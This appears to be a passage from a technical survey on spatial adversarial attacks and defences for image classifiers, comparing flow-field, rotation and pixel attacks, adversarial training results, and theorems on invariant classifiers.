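Alaifari and colleagues came closest to such an experiment by widening ADef's Gaussian filter in attacks on Inception-v3. A wide filter forces neighbouring pixels to move together, which leaves fewer independent movements. The attack's success rate fell from 99.12% without smoothing to 95.91% with a standard deviation of 2 pixels and 67.54% with 8. The average largest displacement in successful warps rose from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels. Losing independent movements made the attack harder but also made the displacements larger, so the results are consistent with both explanations.

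A high success rate on a standard network is also weak evidence that the search works well on an adversarially trained one. With rotations, grid search showed how much the gradient search had missed. No such grid exists for flow fields, so any accuracy reported under a warp attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the gap between them is unknown unless a certificate proves that no allowed warp changes the label.

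### What a success rate means under each budget

stAdv and ADef both succeed about 99% of the time, but the two numbers measure different things. stAdv has no limit on displacement, only a penalty, and the optimiser can pay any penalty if the gain in logits is large enough. Its success rate is the share of images for which the search found a warp at the chosen $\tau$. Without a measurement of the warps or a test on people, it does not show how small they are.

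The trade-off between smoothness and logits also depends on the network. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the classification term ten times larger, while the penalty stays the same. The attacker can then accept a rougher warp. Two networks can therefore have different success rates at $\tau=0.05$ just because their logits differ in scale.

A limit on maximum displacement is the same for every network, and it gives adversarial training a fixed set of warps to search. However, it ignores smoothness. Under a 3-pixel limit, neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions and scramble fine detail, while a smooth shift of 4 pixels is not allowed. Alaifari and colleagues note that the limit may be too strict for smooth warps, and some of the failures with the widest filter were warps that changed the label but exceeded 3 pixels. The limit is also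 relatively looser for smaller images, because 3 pixels is 11% of the width of an MNIST image but 1% of the width of a 299-pixel photograph.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, put a scale on this by measuring visibility and success together. They used a version of stAdv with a fixed bound, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked a network trained against that attack. Participants saw the original and the warped image one after the other, for a second each, and said whether they were the same. Each bound received about 1,000 judgements:

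| | Bound 0.025 | Bound 0.05 | Bound 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged different | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Attack success | 28.1% | 34.7% | 55.4% |

Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different. Against that baseline, the smallest warps were close to invisible, but the largest were noticeable. The same attack succeeded 28% of the time with less visible warps and 55% of the time with more visible ones.

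Later attacks have made comparisons harder. *STBA* (2024), a paper on attacks with a limited number of queries, lists methods that combine a warp with pixel changes, warp an image in the YUV colour space, or apply the flow field to a generative model's internal representation of the image. In the last case, the length of a displacement vector no longer measures how far anything in the picture has moved.

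### Training on warped images

The simplest defence blurs the input without changing the network. Xiao and colleagues replaced each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which restored accuracy on stAdv images to between 59% and 80% on MNIST and to 45% and 50% on CIFAR-10. When they ran the attack through the blur as well, it succeeded nearly every time.

Alaifari and colleagues tried adversarial training on MNIST with ADef as the inner search, and compared it with ordinary PGD training on pixel changes of up to 0.3. They attacked each network with both methods:

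| Trained against | Network | ADef success | PGD success | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADef | MNIST-A | 54.16% | 100.00% | 98.95% |
| ADef | MNIST-B | 45.07% | 100.00% | 98.79% |
| PGD | MNIST-A | 6.67% | 5.81% | 98.36% |
| PGD | MNIST-B | 20.35% | 5.84% | 98.74% |

Training on ADef's warps roughly halved ADef's success rate, while training on PGD's pixel changes reduced it much further. Alaifari and colleagues found this remarkable but wanted tests on ImageNet before drawing conclusions. On standard networks, the largest change ADef made to any pixel averaged about 0.75, more than twice the PGD limit, so the result is not simply due to the warps falling within that limit.

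Part of the explanation is likely that ADef is a poor inner search. It stops as soon as the label changes, so the network trains on images it only just misclassifies. PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as its budget and steps allow. The min-max formula calls for the highest loss in the set, which ADef was not designed to find. PGD training may also leave the network with gradients that mislead ADef. ADef's step becomes very long when the sensitivities $d_p$ are small, and a warp longer than 3 pixels counts as a failure. Alaifari and colleagues did not test the PGD-trained networks with a gradient-free search, so the 6.67% may overstate MNIST-A's robustness.

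Training against warps works better with a bounded attack. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of bounded stAdv per image and tested it with 200 steps. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.0% with standard training to 53.9%, while natural accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2%. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, accuracy under attack rose from 0.0% to 65.3%, and natural accuracy fell from 89.1% to 77.1%.

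Doubling the bound in training while keeping the old one in testing raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack to 76.1% and lowered natural accuracy by only another 2.3 points. Widening the range of rotations had gained Engstrom's networks two or three points on the same dataset. Laidlaw and colleagues conjecture that a wider variety of warps in training carries over better to new images. Another possible reason is that the training attack's ten steps may not reach the worst warps that 200 steps can find, and a larger bound would partly make up for that.

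*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) trains on stAdv images and adds an invariance penalty on the largest distance between the logits of any two warped versions of the same image. The penalties that Yang and colleagues used for rotations instead compare each transformed copy with the original.

### Joint training against warps and pixel changes

Zhang and Wang wanted one network to withstand both warps and pixel changes. They considered stAdv's solver too slow for training and its penalty too indirect for measuring robustness. Their attack limits the length of every displacement vector to 1% of the image width, about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10, and works much like PGD. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the flow, rescales each pixel's gradient vector to length 1, and changes that pixel's displacement by a fixed amount in this direction. It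 then shortens any displacement vector that exceeds the limit. The attack always applies the total flow to the original image, because repeated warping would blur it.

The joint attack produces $x^{\omega}+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a pixel change of at most 8/255, and updates the two parts in turn:

1. Warp the image with the current $\omega$, add the current $\delta$, and use the gradient of the loss to update $\omega$.
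2. Warp the original image with the new $\omega$, add the same $\delta$, and use a fresh gradient to update $\delta$.

Zhang and Wang trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with one step or several steps of each attack, and tested them with 20 steps:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Under pixel attack | Under warp attack | Under joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
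| Pixel, several steps | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Warp, several steps | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Joint, several steps | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
| Pixel, one step | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Warp, one step | 94.1% | 35.8% | 65.7% | 30.5% |
| Joint, one step | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

Training on warps gives the best result against warps, and training on both warps and pixel perturbations gives by far the best result against the joint attack. Each kind of training also helps against the other kind of attack. This is to be expected at this budget, because a warp of 0.3 pixels is in effect a pixel perturbation that the attacker can apply only where the image has contrast. It mixes 30% of the neighbour's value into a pixel, which changes the pixel by 0.3 on a sharp black-and-white edge, nearly ten times the pixel budget, but by almost nothing in a smooth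 area.

The double update seems to matter. A network trained with a single gradient for both parts reached 23.8% accuracy under the joint attack, and one trained on a warp attack followed by a separate pixel attack reached 31.8%. Changing the pixels before warping worked somewhat better than the order above, with 59.8% accuracy under the original joint attack and 62.1% when the attacker also reversed the order.

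The one-step results need more caution. One-step training usually gives a weaker defence than training with several steps, but here it did 23 points better under the joint attack. One reason could be that the recipe also aims each attack at a random wrong class and softens the training labels. Another is that one-step training can distort the loss around each image so that gradient attacks with few steps fail. Zhang and Wang's results show signs of this. The network trained with a single gradient for both parts was more accurate under a one-step pixel attack (95.5%) than on untouched images (91.8%). For the main joint network, extending the pixel attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 52.7%.

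That last figure is lower than the 53.1% under the joint attack, even though a joint attacker could leave the image unwarped and change only the pixels. The true accuracy under joint attacks is therefore at most 52.7%, and probably well below it. Networks trained with smaller budgets held up better. With a pixel budget of 2/255 and a warp budget of 0.1 pixels in training, 100 attack steps lowered accuracy only from 68.7% to 67.5%. Zhang and Wang also tried attack images made on a second joint network, which left an accuracy of about 80%, but transferred attacks are usually weak, so this result does not rule out that the measured accuracy under joint attacks is too high. An independent evaluation with longer attacks, restarts and a gradient-free search would show how far the true accuracy is below 53.1%.

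### When the label has to move with the image

Warping a picture of a cat doesn't change its class label, but in segmentation the label is a map that assigns a class to every pixel. If a warp moves the wall of the heart by 3 pixels, the correct outline moves by 3 pixels too. Training on the warped image with the old outline would teach the network to draw the outline in the wrong place.

Warping a scan can change which label is correct at each pixel. One solution is to apply the same flow field to the label map. Another is to undo the warp on the network's prediction, then compare the result with the prediction for the original image. The second method also works on scans without labels, but it requires a warp that has an inverse. A freely chosen flow field may not have one, because it can fold the image over itself.

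Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, take this second approach with a method called AdvChain. It assigns a velocity to every point and moves the image content along these velocities for one unit of time, rather than choosing displacements directly. Paths in a smooth, fixed velocity field never cross, so the tissue cannot fold, and reversing the velocities undoes the warp. For a 192-pixel heart scan, the field has only 12 by 12 control points with two velocity components each, or 288 parameters. The inner search starts from a random field and takes one gradient step to increase the disagreement between the two predictions, measured pixel by pixel and along the outlines.

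Chen and colleagues compared this with random warps of the same kind, using three labelled patients and a further 25 (heart) or 11 (prostate) without labels. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and the true region, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match:

| Transformation | Heart: random | Heart: adversarial | Prostate: random | Prostate: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
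| Rotation, shift and scaling | 0.770 | 0.789 | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| Smooth warp | 0.784 | 0.801 | 0.610 | 0.641 |
| Random chain, including noise and brightness | 0.780 | 0.808 | 0.627 | 0.649 |

The adversarial version scores higher every time, by up to three points. All these scores are for ordinary scans, so they measure whether the search helps a network generalise from few labels, not how the network would cope with an adversary. The prostate test set has only six patients. On the heart scans, a single gradient step helped as much with the five parameters in the first row as with the 288 in the second. A gradient can evidently be useful for training even with few parameters, as it was when Yang and colleagues used one to adjust random rotations slightly to increase the loss.

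Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, use the first solution for SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. A second network takes the image features and the object's outline as input and outputs a flow field with a limited maximum displacement, which warps both the image and the label map. During training, a special layer reverses the sign of the gradient before it reaches the warping network, so one backward pass trains SAM2 to lower the segmentation loss and the warping network to raise it. This removes the inner loop of repeated gradient steps. However, one set of weights has to produce harmful warps for all images, and these may be weaker than warps found by a separate search for each image.

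They mainly aim to make the model's uncertainty high where its predictions are wrong, with worst-case accuracy as a secondary goal. Segmentation improved across 23 kinds of images absent from the training data, but the training also included adversarial colour changes and a new output stage, so the gain is not due to warps alone.

How realistic a warp looks may matter as much as whether it is adversarial. *NSegment* (2025) reports that random elastic warps of aerial images lowered segmentation accuracy, and attributes this to unrealistic visual cues. The paper warped images and label maps in separate tests, so a mismatch between them could also have contributed. *UniDR* (2026) instead learns from real brain scans how anatomy varies between people. Adding its generated warps to the training data improved segmentation by 1% to 5% across brain structures, without searching for worst-case warps.

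## Cross-tests between pixel robustness and spatial robustness

Two MNIST networks resisted ADef's warps better after adversarial training against pixel changes than after training on the warps themselves. Other tests of pixel-trained networks gave very different results, depending on how far the attack moved the image's content and how it searched for a transformation.

### Pixel-trained networks under rotations and shifts

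Engstrom and colleagues also ran their rotation and shift attacks on networks trained with PGD against L-infinity perturbations:

| | MNIST, standard | MNIST, pixel-trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural accuracy | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| After gradient search | 79.84% | 81.23% | 62.69% | 33.24% |
| After worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 51.18% | 20.13% | 19.38% |
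| Grid accuracy | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.80% | 34.13% | 66.17% | 59.02% |
| Grid, rotations only | 70.98% | 72.03% | 24.71% | 20.98% |

On MNIST, pixel training lowers grid accuracy under shifts by 56 points but hardly changes accuracy under rotations alone. Engstrom and colleagues don't explain this. Blur from interpolation is an unlikely cause, because rotations blur the strokes too.

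On CIFAR-10, pixel training raises grid accuracy by about three points, but it stays very low. The pixel-trained network also has lower natural accuracy, so it helps to compare only the images each network classifies correctly when untransformed. On these images, the pixel-trained network is about as fragile as the standard one. Under rotations alone, the standard network classifies 27% of them correctly at every grid point, and the pixel-trained network 26%. Under shifts alone, the figures are 71% and 74%.

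On CIFAR-10, the grid shows no large drop in spatial robustness from pixel training, but the gradient search, on its own, misleadingly suggests that robustness nearly halves. The gradient search lowers the standard network's accuracy to 62.69% and the pixel-trained network's to 33.24%. This gap arises because the search finds a larger share of the failures on the pixel-trained network, perhaps because pixel training makes the loss change more smoothly as the image rotates.

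### Pixel and spatial attacks together

Engstrom and colleagues also combined the two attacks by running PGD on the pixels of rotated and shifted images, choosing the rotations and shifts either at random or by grid search. The combined attack lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the drops each attack caused alone.

Suppose a pixel attack fools 20% of the images and a rotation fools 30%. If the rotation fools every image that the pixel attack does, the two together fool 30%. If they succeed independently, the total is 44%, and if they fool entirely different images, it is 50%. A total equal to the sum therefore suggests that the attacks exploit different weaknesses, although a combined attack can also fool images that neither attack could fool alone. The drops in accuracy can't add up once their sum exceeds natural accuracy, and on the standard CIFAR-10 network the grid attack alone leaves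 almost no accuracy for a pixel attack to remove.

Zhang and Wang's results for small warps follow a similar pattern. Their network trained jointly with several attack steps lost 26.0 points of accuracy to the pixel attack, 16.2 to the warp attack and 46.8 to both combined, slightly more than the sum. Their pixel-trained network lost 40.8, 40.1 and 74.1 points, slightly less than the sum. Good accuracy under each attack separately is therefore weak evidence of good accuracy under both.

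### Flow-field attacks on pixel-trained networks

Pixel training partly protects networks against flow-field attacks. Xiao and colleagues ran stAdv on a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 and succeeded 49.19% of the time, compared with 99.56% on the undefended network. A strong pixel attack with a budget of 8/255 succeeded 21.4% of the time on the PGD-trained network. For a larger wide ResNet, PGD training lowered stAdv's success rate from 98.84% to 31.6%, and the pixel attack succeeded 13.9% of the time on the trained network. On MNIST, stAdv succeeded 28% to 50% of the time across three networks and three kinds of pixel training.

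These numbers may overstate or understate the benefit, because stAdv sets no fixed limit on the size of the warp and its success depends on the scale of the logits. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, which could lower stAdv's success rate even if equally small warps still caused errors.

A bounded version of stAdv avoids this problem. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) used it on a CIFAR-10 wide ResNet trained against L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, which had 50.98% accuracy under pixel attacks and 6.34% under stAdv. Another result for the same kind of training is 14.87% under stAdv, so the figure varies considerably between runs. Networks trained against L2 perturbations of 0.5 reached only 0.79% and 2.08% under stAdv. The standard network tested by Laidlaw and colleagues had 0.0%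 accuracy under such an attack, so pixel training helped only a little.

The same L-infinity-trained network kept 51.00% accuracy under an elastic attack, which also warps the image. The elastic and stAdv attacks have different limits and unmatched strengths, so the accuracy gap between them does not show that elastic warps are harmless. The comparison also has no standard network, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 51% comes from pixel training.

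On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, L-infinity training gave 61.32% accuracy under stAdv, while L2 training with a budget of 1 gave 10.65%. The size of the pixel budget could explain much of the difference. If the images have the usual 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12, so the L2-trained network was trained on far smaller perturbations. On CIFAR-10, where the corresponding distance of 1.7 is closer to the L2 budget of 0.5, the L-infinity-trained network also did better against stAdv.

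### Benchmarks with attacks absent from training

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. None of the networks had been trained on stAdv or elastic warps. To make the attacks comparable, it divided each network's accuracy under an attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack, then multiplied by 100. For example, a network with 20% accuracy would score 40 if the specialised ResNet-18 had 50% accuracy.

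The two warp attacks were generally the hardest. The best average score against stAdv was 50.35, from a network trained on a perceptual measure of image similarity. The best defence against elastic warps was a pixel defence, L-infinity training, which averaged 38.48 and kept well under half the accuracy that training directly on those warps provides. Every network also fell below random guessing on at least one attack in the benchmark.

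Pixel training can transfer much better if it includes a penalty. The 2025 study by Dai and colleagues adds the average over images of

$$\max_{x'}\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2$$

to the training loss, where $x'$ is a pixel-perturbed copy of $x$ and $f$ gives the logits. This is close to the squared-distance penalty that Yang and colleagues used for rotations. With a penalty weight of 1, an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under stAdv rose from 2.08% to 48.23%, although it never saw a warped image in training. Its accuracy under L2 attacks stayed at about 70%, and its natural accuracy fell from 91.17% to 89.43%.

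Dai and colleagues motivate the penalty with a bound on the gap between a network's losses under two attacks. If the loss changes by at most $M$ times the distance the logits move, the triangle inequality gives

$$L_1-L_2\le M\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in C_1(x)}\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x)}\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2\Big],$$

where $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ are the images that the two attacks can produce. (Their version adds a small term for estimating the average from a sample.) Training on pixel changes directly reduces only the pixel term. The warp term can stay large, so the bound does not guarantee the improvement seen in the experiment.

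The test attack took 20 steps, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues used 200. Since the penalty changes the logits that the attack uses, a longer search with restarts might lower the 48.23%. The gain is large enough to justify running that search.

Neither of these studies tests rotations or whole-image shifts. *MultiRobustBench* describes such global transformations as weaker than stAdv, which is hard to reconcile with Engstrom's grid results.

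### Opposite trends for flow fields and rotations

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether pixel robustness can help against one spatial attack and hurt against another. They trained networks with increasing numbers of PGD steps on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of photographs of everyday objects. They then attacked each network with flow fields and with a gradient attack on the whole picture's position and shape. On all three datasets, as pixel robustness rose, networks became more robust to flow fields but less robust to the whole-picture attack.

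Sun and colleagues interpret this as a difference between local and global weaknesses. A flow field mostly disturbs pixels along edges, while a rotation moves the whole object. To look for a cause, they computed saliency maps, which show how strongly the correct class's score depends on each pixel, averaged over 100 noisy copies of an image. In pixel-trained networks, the high values were concentrated around object outlines. Flow-trained networks showed the same pattern with more noise, and in networks trained on rotations the high values were spread over more of the image. They conclude that pixel and flow robustness both rely on shape, while robustness to rotations needs a broader representation. That would make the trade-off with rotations fundamental, in line with earlier work by Kamath and others.

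They compared several kinds of training on CIFAR-10. Each score averages accuracy over attacks with different numbers of steps:

| Training | Pixel attack | Flow-field attack | Whole-picture attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.82% | 9.34% | 57.28% |
| PGD on pixels | 70.24% | 72.29% | 18.94% |
| Integrated spatial | 12.11% | 83.63% | 40.96% |
| Highest of the losses | 52.04% | 85.31% | 40.06% |
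| Average of the losses | 49.68% | 79.88% | 64.98% |
| Pareto | 51.65% | 80.38% | 66.36% |

The rise for flow fields fits the other evidence, but the fall from 57.28% to 18.94% calls for caution. Engstrom's results show a similar fall under gradient search, from 62.69% to 33.24%, but no loss under grid search. Sun and colleagues also used gradient search, with 3 to 15 steps on CIFAR-10, and did not run a grid search, so their attack may just work better on pixel-trained networks.

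Their whole-picture attack changes all six numbers of an affine transformation, so it can stretch and shear the picture as well as rotate and shift it. On CIFAR-10, each step changes every number by 0.05. If the coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, as is usual for this kind of code, 15 steps can shift the picture by 12 pixels, four times Engstrom's limit. Some of these images may no longer show enough of the object to identify it.

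The saliency maps don't settle the question either, because they show that the networks use the picture differently but not that this difference causes the fall. The networks in the last two rows of the table both beat the standard one under all three attacks, which is evidence against a strict trade-off.

### The integrated attack and Pareto training

The integrated spatial attack in the table applies an affine transformation and a flow field together:

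$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=A\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}+\omega(u,v).$$

$A$ is a 2 by 3 matrix that moves the whole picture, and $\omega$ gives each pixel its own extra displacement. At each step, the attack changes all the parameters in the direction that raises the loss, with separate step sizes for $A$ and $\omega$. It then clips them to their limits. Sun and colleagues plotted the loss and found a much smoother surface than Engstrom had found for rotations and shifts alone. They conclude that the extra flow parameters largely remove the problem of local peaks.

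The plots are weak evidence for that. They show a thin slice through more than 2,000 dimensions, and the search could miss the worst angle even if that slice is smooth. Training on this attack lowered the CIFAR-10 score under the whole-picture attack from 57.28% to 40.96%, although it raised the scores on MNIST and Caltech-256. A better test would be to try a grid of angles and shifts and optimise the flow field at each point.

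Pareto training tries to balance ordinary accuracy with all three kinds of robustness. A result is Pareto optimal if no loss can go down without another going up. Let $L_0$ be the ordinary loss and $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ the losses under the pixel, flow-field and whole-picture attacks. At each update, the method chooses weights $\alpha_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=0}^{3}\sum_{j=0}^{3}\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_iL_i-\alpha_jL_j)^2\big],$$

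subject to $\sum_{i=1}^{3}\alpha_i\mathbb{E}[L_i]=r$, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. It then updates the network on the weighted sum of the four losses. The first expression keeps the weighted losses close together, so that no attack dominates. A larger $r$ shifts weight from the ordinary loss to the attacks.

In the table, the Pareto method beats a plain average by less than two points per attack. The advantage was clearer when Sun and colleagues doubled the pixel budget in training to about 16/255. The plain average then overemphasized pixel robustness, and its natural accuracy was only 56.39%, compared with 71.68% for a Pareto network with similar pixel robustness.

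In that experiment, the network with a natural accuracy of 56.39% scored 82.45% under flow-field attacks, which would be impossible if both were shares of the whole test set. The scores must cover only the images that each network classifies correctly before the attack, which makes networks with low natural accuracy look better. As a share of all test images, the standard network's score under the whole-picture attack is about 52%. The Pareto network with the highest natural accuracy, 82.64%, reaches 55%, and the network trained on the plain average reaches 29%. Pareto training therefore adds pixel and flow robustness with little loss of accuracy under the whole-picture attack, but it hardly improves on the standard network there.

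### Training only on robust features

Another test of the link between the two kinds of robustness changes the training images instead of the training procedure. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that images contain robust features, such as pointed ears, and non-robust features, which predict the label but can be reversed by tiny pixel changes. They used a network adversarially trained against pixel attacks to build a version of CIFAR-10 in which only the robust features indicate the label. Ordinary training on these images gives a network some resistance to pixel attacks.

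Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, asked whether it also helps against rotations and shifts. They trained three kinds of network on ordinary images and on the robust versions, then tested them on the 775-point grid:

| Training images | ResNet-50 | Quarter-turn equivariant ResNet | Spatial transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.28% | 19.36% | 19.94% |
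| Robust features only | 9.88% | 10.78% | 10.09% |
| Ordinary, with random rotations | 35.42% | 53.19% | 67.47% |
| Robust features only, with random rotations | 24.53% | 34.57% | 48.64% |

Training on the robust images lowers grid accuracy in every case. It also lowers natural accuracy by about ten points, from 94.84% to 84.75% for the first ResNet-50, but this does not explain the whole drop in grid accuracy. Of the images that this network classifies correctly when upright, 16% are still classified correctly under the grid attack after ordinary training, compared with 12% after training on the robust images. With random rotations in training, the figures are 38% and 29%.

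Features that resist pixel changes are evidently not enough to resist rotations. It is less certain that they make a network more vulnerable to rotations, because the rebuilt images may also vary less in pose and position than the originals. Wang and Horne followed a ResNet-34 through its training on ordinary images. The grid attack succeeded about 89% to 95% of the time throughout, while the success rate of pixel attacks rose early on, as natural accuracy went from 60% to 80%. Reliance on non-robust features might explain the rise for pixel attacks, but it would not explain why the network was vulnerable to rotations from the start.

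### Spatially robust networks under pixel attack

Training on spatial transformations gives limited protection against pixel attacks. PGD fooled ADef-trained MNIST networks every time, and Zhang and Wang's warp-trained network kept 18.7% accuracy under their pixel attack. Sun and colleagues' integrated training raised the score against pixel attacks from 0.82% to 12.11% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 29.40% to 0.24% on MNIST.

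Training on warps can also reduce a network's existing pixel robustness. In their 2025 study, Dai and colleagues took an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it for ten more passes on stAdv images alone. Accuracy under stAdv rose from 2.08% to 54.5%, while accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.45%. Ten further passes on L-infinity perturbations then reduced stAdv accuracy to 11.17%. With the logit penalty, L2 accuracy fell only to 62.22%, and stAdv accuracy later fell from 61.5% to 47.33%.

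Much of this is forgetting, and it doesn't prove that the two goals conflict. Dai and colleagues trained a network from scratch on whichever of four attacks (stAdv, L-infinity, L2 and a colour change) had the highest loss for each image. Its accuracy was 52.3% under stAdv, 41.69% under L-infinity attacks and 57.62% under L2 attacks. It classified 37.44% of the images correctly under all four attacks, compared with 1.24% for the L2-trained network.

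Equivariant networks might offer a cheaper route, because they need no attacks during training. Wang and colleagues claim in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that building rotations into a network also protects it against pixel changes. Their strongest example is a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network equivariant to quarter-turns. These are accuracies under L-infinity attacks, where a budget of 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255:

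| | Attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant, ordinary training | One gradient step | 67.09% | 60.23% |
| | PGD | 52.37% | 37.80% |
| Ordinary network, PGD-trained | One gradient step | 66.1% | 57.3% |
| | PGD | 54.0% | 42.1% |

On these numbers, equivariance alone nearly matches adversarial training. That would be remarkable, since PGD reduces the accuracy of ordinary undefended networks to about zero at this budget. But Wang and colleagues used only the one-step attack and PGD, which both follow the network's gradients and can miss adversarial examples when those gradients are unhelpful. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients, would be a much stronger test.

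Another of their results gives more reason for doubt. They attacked five networks, four of them partly equivariant, on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, blur, brightness changes and other distortions. At an attack budget of 0.03, every network averaged below 1% accuracy. The network with rotation and scale branches had been the most robust on clean images, but at a budget of 0.01 it averaged 2.95% on corrupted ones, less than the ordinary network's 7.28%. This suggests that robustness measured on clean images can be lost when the images are corrupted, but it does not refute the 52.37% in the table, because that fully equivariant network was not part of this test.

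The theory behind the claim does not establish it either. Wang and colleagues prove that an equivariant network's gradient has the same length at an image and at its rotated copies. The network is therefore equally sensitive at all four quarter-turns, but that sensitivity can still be very high. Their proof then assumes that no nearby point has a larger gradient than the image itself, which does not follow from equivariance. Until someone repeats the experiment with stronger attacks, the experiment is weak evidence that spatial equivariance gives pixel robustness.

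### How far pixel training reaches

How well Lp training protects against a spatial attack probably depends more on how far the attack moves the content than on whether it counts as spatial. The claim that Lp training does not transfer to spatial attacks is therefore too broad. At a sharp edge between black and white pixels, a shift of 0.03 pixels changes a pixel value by about 8/255, so a network that resists every pixel change of that size must also resist the shift. A warp that moves pixels by up to 0.03 pixels along each axis changes their values by at most about twice as much. Smoother parts of a picture allow larger shifts, but a three-pixel shift or a 30-degree rotation usually changes pixel values far beyond the limit used in Lp training.

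Lp training at the usual budgets gives little or no protection against worst-case rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 10%, and on MNIST it made a network much more vulnerable to shifts. It often gives partial protection against small warps, though the amount varies widely with the dataset, the budget and the attack. The evidence for rotations and shifts comes mainly from Engstrom's two pixel-trained networks, neither of them trained on ImageNet. Testing pixel-trained networks with a fine grid search, while widening the range from a hundredth of a pixel to several pixels, would show where the protection ends.

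## Mathematical results on what spatial robustness costs

Spatial training lowered natural accuracy in some experiments and raised it in others, and it sometimes lowered pixel robustness too. Experiments alone can't show whether these drops come from the task itself or from limited data and imperfect training. Mathematical results can help because they concern the best possible classifier for a given distribution of images.

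### Why the best worst-case classifier is invariant

Call a set of images a family if they are all slightly rotated or shifted versions of one another and all occur in the data. Let $G(x)$ be the family of image $x$. A classifier $f$ is invariant if it gives the same output to every member of a family. Yang and colleagues compare the natural loss with the worst-case loss over the family:

$$L_{\text{nat}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big],\qquad L_{\text{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in G(X)}\ell(f(x'),Y)\Big].$$

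They prove two theorems for the case where $f$ can be any invariant function:

1. Every minimiser of $L_{\text{rob}}$ is invariant, and the invariant function with the lowest natural loss also minimises $L_{\text{rob}}$.
2. If every image in a family has the same label probabilities, the minimiser of $L_{\text{rob}}$ also minimises $L_{\text{nat}}$. Spatial robustness then costs no natural accuracy.

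To see why the first theorem holds, take one family and let $A$ be the set of outputs that $f$ gives to its members. The adversary knows the label and can choose any output in $A$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a\in A}\ell(a,Y)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{a\in A}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,Y)\big]\;\ge\;\min_{a}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a,Y)\big].$$

A classifier that assigns the single best output $a^*$ to every member of the family attains the right-hand side. A classifier whose output varies within the family cannot do better, because the variation only gives the adversary more outputs to choose from.

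For example, suppose a family consists of an upright and a tilted version of a blurry picture, and the label is "dog" in 80% of cases for both. A classifier assigns "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the upright version and 0.7 for the tilted one. The adversary shows the tilted version when the label is "dog", for a loss of 0.36, and the upright version when it is not, for a loss of 2.30. The average loss is 0.75. A classifier that assigns 0.8 to both versions has an average loss of 0.50, whichever version the adversary shows.

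The claim that every minimiser is invariant also requires $a^*$ to be the only best output, a condition that Yang and colleagues do not state. Cross-entropy meets this condition when the outputs are probabilities but not when they are logits, because adding the same number to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The second theorem has a short proof. The output that minimizes the natural loss on an image depends only on the image's label probabilities. If these are the same throughout a family, one output is best for all its members, so an invariant classifier can minimize the natural loss on every image. The two losses are equal for an invariant classifier because the adversary cannot raise the loss by replacing an image with another member of its family.

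Yang and colleagues add a converse. If the data cover every family completely, then under a further condition on the loss, every minimiser of the natural loss is also invariant. With unlimited data, ordinary training would then produce spatial robustness on its own. SVHN, whose house numbers appear at various angles, is closer to this case than CIFAR-10, where most objects are upright. A classifier's output on tilted pictures that never occur in the data does not affect its natural loss, which explains how it can have high natural accuracy but a grid accuracy below 10%.

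### A 6 that turns into a 9

The condition on labels matters, as a single handwritten shape shows. Suppose it appears upright, as a 6, in 90% of cases and upside down, as a 9, in the other 10%. Two classifiers compare as follows:

| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Worst case, rotations up to 180° | Worst case, rotations up to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "6" | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Answers "6" or "9", whichever orientation is nearer | 100% | 0% | 100% |

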